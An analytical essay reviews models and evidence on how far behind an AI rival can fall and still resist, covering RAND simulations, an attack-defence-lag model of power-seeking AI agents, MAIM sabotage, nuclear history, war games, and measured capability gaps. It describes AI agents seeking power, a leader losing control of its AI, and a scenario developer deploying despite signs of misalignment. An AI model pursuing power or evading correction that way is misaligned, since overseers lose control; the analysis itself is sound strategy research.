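RAND draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of draws are positive. Given the other ranges, a positive value always makes the lead grow, so RAND assumed divergence in more than 60% of runs by choosing these ranges.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (about 78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs (about 5%) did, and the gap closed in more than half of those 1,500.

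About half of all runs reach a 100-fold gap. The percentages in the table mostly reflect how much of the λx range RAND placed above zero. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but saw only a one-in-five chance of self-reinforcing technology would get about 20%.

RAND checked that its results don't depend much on the exact threshold, the depreciation rate or capital's share of income, but none of these matters nearly as much as the range for λx. The ranges for β and ρ are also very uncertain. RAND draws both parameters uniformly from 0 to 1 and says these effects have no empirical precedent.

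The remaining 28% of runs diverge but don't reach a 100-fold gap by year 20. In these, the leader's income averages only 1.3 times the follower's. RAND presumably averaged the logarithms, since a few of these runs end with gaps of more than 50-fold, which would pull an ordinary average well above 1.3. Still, in many runs that RAND classes as showing a decisive economic advantage, the two blocs' incomes are fairly close after two decades. A follower in that position could probably compete and defend itself, and would have a long time to change course.

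The simulations show that a lead can grow without self-reinforcing research, and that a follower could be in trouble even if the leader's technology leaked fairly freely. They are much weaker evidence of how likely either outcome is.

### Acting after the gap is obvious

For the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, RAND also tested what would have happened if the follower had intervened once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. *Full-stack denial* means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains to slow its research and data-centre construction. *Ecosystem containment* means using technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

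| Intervention | 100-fold gap averted, self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap averted, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial almost always works when the lead depends on accumulating hardware, but rarely when the technology gap is self-reinforcing. When it fails in the latter case, it delays the 100-fold gap by 1.3 years on average. If the follower acts earlier, strong denial prevents the gap in about a quarter of these cases.

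The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs, and the 11.5% depends heavily on how RAND represents the policy. Even strong denial lowers λx by just 0.06, while λx reaches as high as 0.50 in these runs, so most runs remain self-reinforcing whatever else the follower does. Denial might work much better if losing access to new chips slowed AI research more than RAND assumes. How much better depends on whether research can speed up without more compute.

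RAND concludes that the timing of an intervention matters more than its strength. This conclusion fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology better than the runs without it. In the latter, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and tripling its strength at a fivefold gap raises the success rate from 30% to 93%.

It's also unclear who could carry out such a policy. The United States leads in AI and restricts China's access to advanced chips, whereas in RAND's simulations the follower restricts the leader's access. To do that, a follower or its allies would need to control something that the leader's industry can't easily replace.

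### What two blocs leave out

RAND's model has no third countries or alliances, so a frightened neutral country can't join the follower, and the leader's suppliers can't demand a share of its profits. Governments don't respond politically, except through interventions that RAND adds by hand. The model also leaves out war and the possibility that either bloc loses control of its AI. Some of these omissions, particularly the lack of allies, make the follower look weaker than it would be. Including the missing factors could also help the leader, which might find allies of its own or use its income to buy off opposition.

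The model economy produces a single good with one level of technology. In a real economy, a leader could dominate software while depending on others for machinery. *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026) reports that the economist Jason Furman expects being first in AI to matter only in some areas. If he is right, a follower could keep some bargaining power even with a much smaller economy.

RAND also uses λx for two opposing forces, the leader's self-reinforcing progress and the follower's ability to copy it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates them. In its model, the follower starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader has done. How fast it absorbs the leader's work determines how long it takes to catch up. Separating the two forces makes it easier to examine what would happen if a leader became more secretive without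 its research becoming any faster.

Other assumptions can reverse the outcome. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies and finds a stable American lead in output while AI mainly assists human workers. When AI systems produce things independently, growth depends more on how many of them a country has and how capable they are, and China may narrow the gap or overtake the United States. RAND likewise points out that China's capacity to deploy AI widely and build infrastructure could give it an economic advantage without the best AI models, so the country behind in AI research isn't necessarily the follower in RAND's model.

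### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, looks at a more extreme possibility, in which one country ends up producing over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

After AGI, a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would in turn produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, so the larger economy would pull ahead. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

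If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the smaller one is about 14 years behind. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years behind, but once output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead and its economy is 128 times as large. For a country six months behind to face the same gap in size, output would have to double about every 26 days. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may be possible at the limits of technology.

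Trade makes this harder for a single country. If the rest of the world trades freely, it grows as one large economy, and the United States has only about a quarter of world output. Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the rest only if it met all of these conditions:

- It, or its trading bloc, produces more than half of world output.
- It is willing to give up some income in the short term by trading less.
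- It is well coordinated internally.
- It tries hard to stop its technology from spreading.

Davidson thinks AI could plausibly push the American share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would bring the United States to about 70%. The comparison is weak because Britain started at 1% and took four centuries. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

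The condition about technology is probably the hardest to meet. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI instructing workers in German factories on how to build advanced robots. Other companies in Germany could then study the robots, and the German government could tax the business. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the United States richer. Davidson finds it more likely that the United States and its allies would block sales to authoritarian countries, or that a small group would block sales abroad after seizing power.

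A coalition might also hesitate because some of its members could later outgrow the rest. If countries with 51% of world output can outgrow the other 49%, a slightly smaller group of them can later break away and do the same to its former partners. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter a coalition united by ideology, and it wouldn't deter a single country whose government could keep it together.

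### Can copying keep up?

In the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo extends the 2019 argument about leaks and spying to copying in general. He argues that foreign engineers would still need months or years to work out how to make a new product, however fast the leader moves, and that the product would be obsolete by then. Leaks would also become rarer, because fewer humans would know anything worth leaking.

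Davidson replies that the foreign engineers would have AI too. If AI makes inventing a product a hundred times faster, it should also speed up copying, which is easier because the engineers have a finished product to study. This is a good reply if the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's. But Davidson estimates that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead could mean a million times as much effective compute, perhaps equivalent to a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. Davidson accepts that copying might then be too slow.

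But the follower could still catch up economically if building factories and robots takes many more years after the software explosion slows and the follower's AI catches up. Kokotajlo expects the industrial expansion to begin before the software explosion ends, and to move so fast that six months would be enough for the leader to gain control of more than half of the production that matters for future growth. The leader could also use those months to sabotage its rivals.

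Their disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly physical production can grow, and evidence from AI research is of limited help on that question. Davidson considers a single company with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its rivals have similar AI. Its capital would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson originally estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, but later decided that the nine months should start at the end of the software explosion, when the company's AI would be much better. Davidson still expects the company to fall short, but less confidently. With $250 billion and a six-month lead, which Davidson considers more realistic, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average.

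Suppliers could slow the leader further. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and no competitor can replace it quickly. If the leader were six months ahead, ASML could refuse a bad offer and wait to deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it or lure away its suppliers and staff. Davidson expects even that to take many months, partly because ASML keeps important knowledge offline and in people's heads. Such a delay would use up most of the lead. But if the leader could keep its rivals from developing similar AI for years, ASML would have no comparable buyer to wait for.

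Even an enormous economy might not let the leader dominate a nuclear-armed follower. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but said a country with such a large economic lead would probably also gain the technology to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons before they could retaliate.

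## How far behind a rival can be and still resist

A leader that could overcome every kind of resistance, including nuclear retaliation, would have a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in *Superintelligence* (2014) as having enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination".

The definition concerns what a leader could do, whether or not it tries. It is also very hard to meet, because a leader that could defeat any single rival might still lose to several of them together. Followers could lose most of their influence long before a leader met it.

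Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project might get that far even if AI progress was gradual. People who disagreed often cited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. These critics expected other projects to have AI only slightly weaker than the front-runner's, and coalitions to offset the front-runner's advantage. *Soft-hard takeoff*, one reader's reconstruction of Christiano's reasoning, adds that runners-up with almost equally capable AI could fight back fairly effectively.

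In an exchange with Kokotajlo, Christiano also argued on economic grounds that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, so it would look more like a coalition of states than a company. But Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this could take less and less time as progress accelerated.

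Kokotajlo replied that the second to tenth most powerful countries could together defeat the most powerful one, but don't usually unite to do so. He added that a company wouldn't have to fight a war against its own government if it could gain control through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery.

Christiano's argument works only if the runners-up are close enough behind. How close they must be depends on how quickly each side can attack and defend.

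### Attack, defence and lag

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein have built a simple model of two AI agents that both seek power. Each agent goes through a *takeoff*, after which it is free to act and capable enough to plan an attack or a defence. Three lengths of time then decide the outcome:

- **Lag time** is how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff.
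- **Attack time** is how long an agent needs after takeoff to carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival.
- **Defence time** is how long an agent needs after takeoff to prepare a defence against such attacks.

If the leader attacks and the follower defends, the leader prevails when

attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes three months and a defence takes one. If the follower is four months behind, the leader attacks in month three, before the follower has finished its takeoff, and the follower's defence would not have been ready until month five. If the follower is only one month behind, its defence is ready in month two, and the attack fails in month three.

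With these numbers, a follower can resist if it is less than two months behind. In general, the longest lag it can survive is the attack time minus the defence time:

| Attack time | Defence time | Longest lag the follower can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 3 months | 2½ months | 2 weeks |
| 9 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| 1 month | 3 months | None |

A tenfold speedup shortens the original times to nine days and three days. A follower one month behind is safe at the original speed but loses at the faster one. So if AI speeds up both attack and defence, the same time lead becomes more dangerous for the follower.

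The length of the takeoff doesn't matter in this model because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the leader's and the follower's takeoffs are equally long. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack after its takeoff plus the attack time. The follower can defend itself after the lag, its own takeoff and the defence time, so the two takeoffs cancel out. If the follower has fewer chips and its takeoff lasts longer, the extra time has the same effect as a longer lag.

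The follower might also strike first. Its attack works if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. If attacks take three months and defences take one, a leader that chose to defend would be ready long before the follower could attack. If attacks took one month and defences three, a follower one month behind could strike in month two, while the leader was still preparing its defence. But the leader could have struck in month one, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a follower to attack only if it is very confident that the leader won't. An agent that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, since a rival might be about to strike.

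A leader with more followers is also easier to resist, because it has to defeat every one of them. If one is four months behind and another is one month behind, the leader in the original example can disable the first but not the second. In this version of Christiano's argument, a single follower that is close enough can resist without a coalition.

Nobody knows how long the lag would last or how long attacks and defences would take. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that attack is faster than defence, based on computer security research, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. The balance may shift when both sides invest heavily, because a defender with enough resources can find and fix most of its flaws. In one illustration, they assume that the lag lasts months while attacks and defences take days, and calculate at least a 92% chance that the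 leader's attack would succeed, though this result follows almost entirely from the assumption about the lag.

### From AI agents to developers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein designed the model for conflicts between AI agents, and think that ordinary theories of war better fit a conflict between AI and humanity. Applying the model to companies and states therefore extends it beyond its original purpose. The attack time would be longer because people would have to agree on an attack and carry out its physical parts, but they would also need time to agree on a defence and install it in thousands of hospitals and power stations.

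The model also treats a finished defence as permanent. In a real conflict, a leader whose first attack failed could keep improving its AI and try again.

A more important difference is that a state can prepare a defence before its own AI takeoff. It can rely on weapons it built decades ago. If these still work against the leader's best AI, the state can resist however far behind it is in AI research.

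### Weapons the follower already has

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI) may not be enough to dominate everyone else. Supporters of a race seem to assume that AI at some level of capability will defeat anyone whose AI is one level below. But if progress is continuous, dominance might require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15.

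A rival that is behind in AI can still resist partly because armies need large numbers of weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. A leader that designs a better drone still has to manufacture it in quantity, and slow progress in robotics could delay this. Meanwhile, a follower with more factories might build more drones that are only slightly worse. This argument would be much weaker if AI sped up manufacturing as much as design.

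The other reason is nuclear deterrence. To overcome it, a leader would probably need new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would provide these. They also point out that the leader has to stay in control of its own AI, which gets harder when progress is very fast. But losing that control might not help a follower, who could be worse off under an AI that nobody controls.

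*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what such weapons might be. AI might track submarines through a "transparent ocean", locate mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. The paper distinguishes a monopoly on power, which requires the leader to overcome nuclear deterrence, from "subnuclear dominance", which doesn't. A cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure could give the leader subnuclear dominance. The follower would still have its missiles but might not be willing to start a nuclear war in response to a cyberattack.

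Trying to disarm a nuclear power is also very risky. In Rodriguez's interview about AI and nuclear deterrence, the guests stress that a leader can't test a first strike against the real target, so it could rarely be nearly certain of success. Even a 95% effective strike might not be enough. Against 600 warheads, roughly China's arsenal in 2025, it would leave 30. Cyberattacks may be the most plausible route, because AI can't help a missile reach a bunker 700 metres underground, but it might cut the networks that connect the people inside to their weapons.

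### Sabotage before the leader gets there

A follower could also stop the leader before it has such weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

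The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds model poisoning and attacks on chip supply chains to the possible steps. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position, because large AI projects are relatively easy to damage. To make it more stable, they want states to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what happens inside them, and spell out how they would escalate.

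MAIM could work for a follower far behind the leader in AI, because the follower has to detect the leader's project and be able to damage a building or a computer network. A country two years behind might manage that.

It could also supply a penalty that otherwise seems to be missing from an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares such a race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π and brings a gain of V. If it fails, retaliation causes damage D, and the attacker pays a fixed cost I in either case. Striking is then worthwhile only if V is greater than

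V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

The threat of worse retaliation makes a first strike less attractive. With a 90% chance of success and a fixed cost of 1, V* is about 12 if retaliation would cause damage of 100, and about 112 if it would cause damage of 1,000.

In the paper's model of an AGI race, the threshold for deploying AGI doesn't depend on D. If the leader fails to align its AI, the follower suffers the full damage too, so neither state can protect itself by holding back while the other goes ahead. Sabotage would harm the state that was racing, giving it a reason to stop. Under the different assumptions in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a high enough risk of catastrophe can make pausing a state's best choice even without a threat of sabotage. How high the risk must be depends on the capability gap.

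### Would rivals see it coming?

MAIM requires followers to recognise a bid for superintelligence in time. The blogger thezvi points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that superintelligence is much harder to define than a nuclear bomb. Developers currently do little to hide their work, but that could change. Each state must also believe that its rivals take superintelligence seriously and would act to stop it.

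Rivals can spot a new data centre by satellite, but not a better algorithm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect algorithms and chips to keep improving under MAIM, until developers no longer need huge data centres to go beyond today's frontier. A software intelligence explosion would be particularly hard to spot because it could take place in existing data centres. It might also leave rivals very little time to respond. If AI were making ten years of progress in one year, and a follower took two months to notice and agree on a response, the leader would gain another 20 months of progress at the old pace in the meantime.

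A follower could also see a threat that isn't there. *ai takeoff and nuclear war* points out that a state might go to war because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that a rival is about to gain an insurmountable lead in military research. The essay considers private information of this kind a rare cause of war, but suggests that faster technological change could increase it. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, agents that don't know who is ahead tend to defend themselves. Under MAIM, the follower defends itself by attacking, so the same uncertainty could lead it to attack.

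### Would they act?

Thezvi's other main doubt is whether a follower would carry out the threat. States have often let rivals acquire nuclear weapons, and North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place.

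Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of these preventive strikes hit a nuclear power, so a follower that bombed an American or Chinese data centre would take a far greater risk.

Covert sabotage is less dangerous than missile strikes, but it might stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important AI projects to become much more secure, partly because the projects could use many AI systems to fix their own software. If missile strikes were the only effective option left, a follower would have to choose between accepting the leader's dominance and risking nuclear war.

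Thezvi also questions what a few months of sabotage would achieve. It would probably not achieve much for a follower several years behind. But a follower four months behind could wipe out the lead by delaying the leader for four months, as long as it kept making progress itself. The leader would know this, and could respond by sabotaging the follower's data centres. MAIM therefore seems most useful to a close follower whose own projects are hard to damage.

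### A thirty-year lead

There is some historical evidence of how large a lead has to be before rivals can no longer resist. In a 2019 argument, Kokotajlo assumed that a 30-year lead would have been enough in the industrial era.

To support this premise, Kokotajlo borrows the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo suggests that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939 would have had such an advantage over the world of 1910. At sea, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight against planes 30 years older, the newer planes would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry.

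These examples are convincing about battles but less so about conquest. One reader objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the industry of the time couldn't have supplied enough. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe first and then used its resources.

The same reader brought up Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons in 2001 came from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States had something close to the required technological lead and quickly overthrew the Taliban government, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. A leader in AI might find occupation easier. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance could sustain an unshakable totalitarian regime, which would presumably need far fewer soldiers.

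No great power ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, so nobody can test the premise directly. Shorter leads often disappeared quickly. Britain's *Dreadnought* made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, when it entered service in 1906. Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years.

Kokotajlo shrinks the 30 years in proportion to faster progress, which is reasonable if everything needed for a war speeds up equally. If AI made weapons design ten times as fast but factories only twice as fast, a leader might need closer to 15 years than three to build the equivalent of a 30-year advantage.

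### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, yet it didn't gain control over the Soviet Union in that time.

The United States had very few atomic bombs at first. According to American government figures, it had two in 1945, nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947. In the spring of 1947, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that none was ready for immediate use. The stockpile then grew to 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

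Even 170 atomic bombs might not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but concluded that this wouldn't by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East. The Soviet Union could resist with a conventional army because it was close to places the United States wanted to protect.

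American leaders also had political and moral reasons not to start another war, and the country had sent most of its army home. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. The American nuclear monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin.

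Soviet spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

The United States did not foresee the end of its nuclear monopoly. In the summer of 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. American intelligence was wrong by almost four years about a large industrial project with a well-defined goal, which is a bad sign for any plan that depends on recognising superintelligence in time.

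In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, the attack time was about as long as the lag. By the time the United States had the 133 bombs in that plan, the Soviet Union was about to test its first. But the Soviet Union didn't have an effective nuclear deterrent immediately after its test. In 1950, the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five, and American leaders still didn't try to use this advantage to gain control.

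This is good evidence that a large lead in a single weapon may not be decisive. But an AI leader could be ahead in many technologies at once, and it could copy a new cyberweapon in minutes, whereas the United States needed years to build its stockpile. The outcome also depended partly on what the US government chose to do, and a government that agreed with Russell might have used the monopoly very differently.

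### What happened in 43 war games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising* between 2020 and 2024, and report on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, and all four compete to develop AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

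In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the front-runner from reaching the most advanced AI. The attacker was usually a government allied with one of its companies. Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so no single winner emerged. Teams commonly stole models or research secrets, sometimes late enough to surprise a leader that had neglected its security. Attacks on the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

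Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and at least one team usually broke the agreement. Safety concerns never led a team to delay deploying its most advanced AI, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

The attacks give some support to the idea behind MAIM, since players who had fallen behind often felt justified in using force. But the prospect of an attack evidently didn't deter the front-runners in those games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that military conflict never improved the final outcome, so a follower may be able to stop a leader only by making everyone worse off.

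The games are much less informative about how large a lead must be to matter. US presidential elections took place every two turns, so each turn represented about two years. Two teams that finished on the same turn could have been more than a year apart, and the results couldn't show whether a follower was four months behind the leader or level with it.

The results also partly reflect the rules. Players could win by accumulating military or cyber power, and the facilitators decided whether many of their moves succeeded. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the study with one colleague. They filled in standard reports for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe patterns with words such as "often" instead of counting them. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, many of whom worked on AI or were training to do so. Their decisions show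 which moves informed people consider when they are losing. A real government would have far more to lose by bombing a data centre, so we can't use the games to estimate how often one would do it.

### Rivals in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, covers shorter leads. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research, so its capability lead over its American rivals grows.

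In July 2027, these rivals release AI roughly as good as OpenBrain's was in January. They realise they can't keep up and press for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the company already has the president's support. In one of the two endings, the government transfers most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Six months is too far behind for these companies to restrain the leader, though they lose through politics, without OpenBrain having to attack them.

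China has more options because it has nuclear weapons. It starts about six months behind and steals one of OpenBrain's models. The United States responds with cyberattacks on China's main AI project, but these achieve little because China has already improved its security. By the autumn, China is about two months behind. Both governments consider military action, but neither can be sure an attack would stop the other without unacceptable consequences.

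The scenario's outcome depends on what Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed about automated research, security and politics, so it isn't independent evidence that leads compound. It does show how those assumptions could fit together, and where different ones would change the outcome. For example, if the president had sided with the trailing companies in July, they might have been able to slow OpenBrain down.

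In the scenario, having China close behind limits what the United States could do to China, but it also makes OpenBrain less willing to pause and fix its newest AI when it finds signs of misalignment. The strongest argument against pausing is that China is only two months behind and could take the lead.

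## Measured gaps between AI developers

The followers in *AI 2027* are between two and nine months behind. Real followers are in a similar range, but estimates for a single model can differ by half a year. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models when it came out in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind.

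### From scores to months

Researchers measure a follower's lag by finding when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one today. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 157.3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, has 156.2 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, has 158.6. The frontier therefore passed Kimi K3's level between those two releases, 4.4 to 5.3 months before Kimi K3 came out.

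To build the ECI, Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply scores on it rise with capability. It then gives each model the single number that best predicts all of its results. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) prefers the ECI to indexes with hand-picked weights, partly because it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

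The error bars are wide compared with the lags. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a range that the frontier takes more than four months to cover at its recent pace of 14 points a year. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because some errors affect both scores in the same way. Scores also change as new results come in. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4 in May 2026 but at 161.7 by September, a difference equal to two months of frontier progress.

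A follower may take much longer to reach the leader's current level than the leader took to get there from the follower's level. scaling01 puts Kimi K3 about five months behind, but expects Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The forecast has a range of roughly 9 to 14 months and assumes that Chinese progress continues along its past trend.

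### Open-weight and Chinese models

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the frontier since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. The increase is well within the uncertainty, and Epoch AI changed its method slightly between the two estimates. The gap also varied widely over the longer period. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

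Chinese models have been further behind than open-weight models overall. Epoch AI estimates that they trailed American models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese developer matched until May 2024. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the open-weight gap is smaller, partly because Meta's open models were sometimes ahead of the Chinese ones and partly because Epoch AI was more generous about near-ties in the open-weight comparison.

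The release of Kimi K3 cut the best Chinese model's lag behind the best American model from 8.9 points to 5.2 in one day.

CAISI's tests give longer lags for earlier Chinese models. They found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. As an American agency, CAISI has some interest in finding American models ahead, but it chose its benchmarks for the DeepSeek evaluation before seeing the results, and Epoch AI's scores roughly match its finding, putting V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5.

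CAISI's scale also gives a more concrete idea of what such a gap means. Like Epoch AI, it treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales θ so that 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, the formula predicts that V4 Pro solves it about 39% of the time. The gap might hardly matter to a customer who can check the answer and try again, but it would matter much more in a long task where every step has to succeed.

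### Cyber skills

Several groups have separately measured the lag in computer security, the field where it most directly determines how long defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the best open-weight models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind the frontier. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months.

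The range partly reflects the type of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there are fewer of them and a model may get stuck because it lacks either security skills or the ability to carry out a long plan.

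CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The lag has probably shrunk since early 2025, but there is no sign that it will disappear soon.

A model that trails by a few months can still lack the most dangerous abilities. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never produced an attack that could run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, poorly defended network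 by itself. The test network had no active defenders, which made the attack easier.

### Lags between American companies

On Epoch AI's scores, the lead among American companies changed hands nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI held it for most of that period. Google held it twice, for less than a month each time, and Anthropic took it back in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Some of the margins are too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus, for example, overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points.

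Before Fable 5, Anthropic was usually a little behind the frontier. Each of the four flagship models it released between November 2025 and May 2026 matched a frontier model that was seven weeks to three months old.

The table shows each company's best public model as of 1 September 2026. A company's lag is the time between the release of the newest frontier model it had matched and the release of its own model. Scores within one point count as equal.

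| Company | Best model | ECI | Points behind Fable 5 | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | Led until June |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 6 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 6 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6 months |
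| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 | 7.3 | 8 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 8 months |

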